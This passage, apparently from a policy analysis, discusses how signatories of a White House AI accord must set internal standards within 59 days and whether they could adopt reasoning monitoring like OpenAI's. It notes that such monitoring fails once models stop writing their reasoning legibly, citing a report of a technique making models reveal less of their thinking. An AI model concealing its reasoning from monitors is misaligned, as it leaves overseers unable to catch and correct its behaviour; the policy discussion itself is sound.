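The other signatories of the White House accord have to set minimum internal standards by the end of January, 59 days after the task force agreed on the dates. They could adopt monitoring like OpenAI's in that time if they already have most of the parts. A method that needs a new training run would almost certainly be ready too late for the first version of the standards. Since the companies write these standards themselves, they can leave out anything they consider too expensive.

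Monitoring of this kind works only while models write their reasoning in a form that people or other models can read, and more spending can't fix that weakness. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) cites a September report that OpenAI was trying a technique that would make its models reveal less of their thinking. If the company adopts that technique widely, its monitoring could catch much less for the same money.
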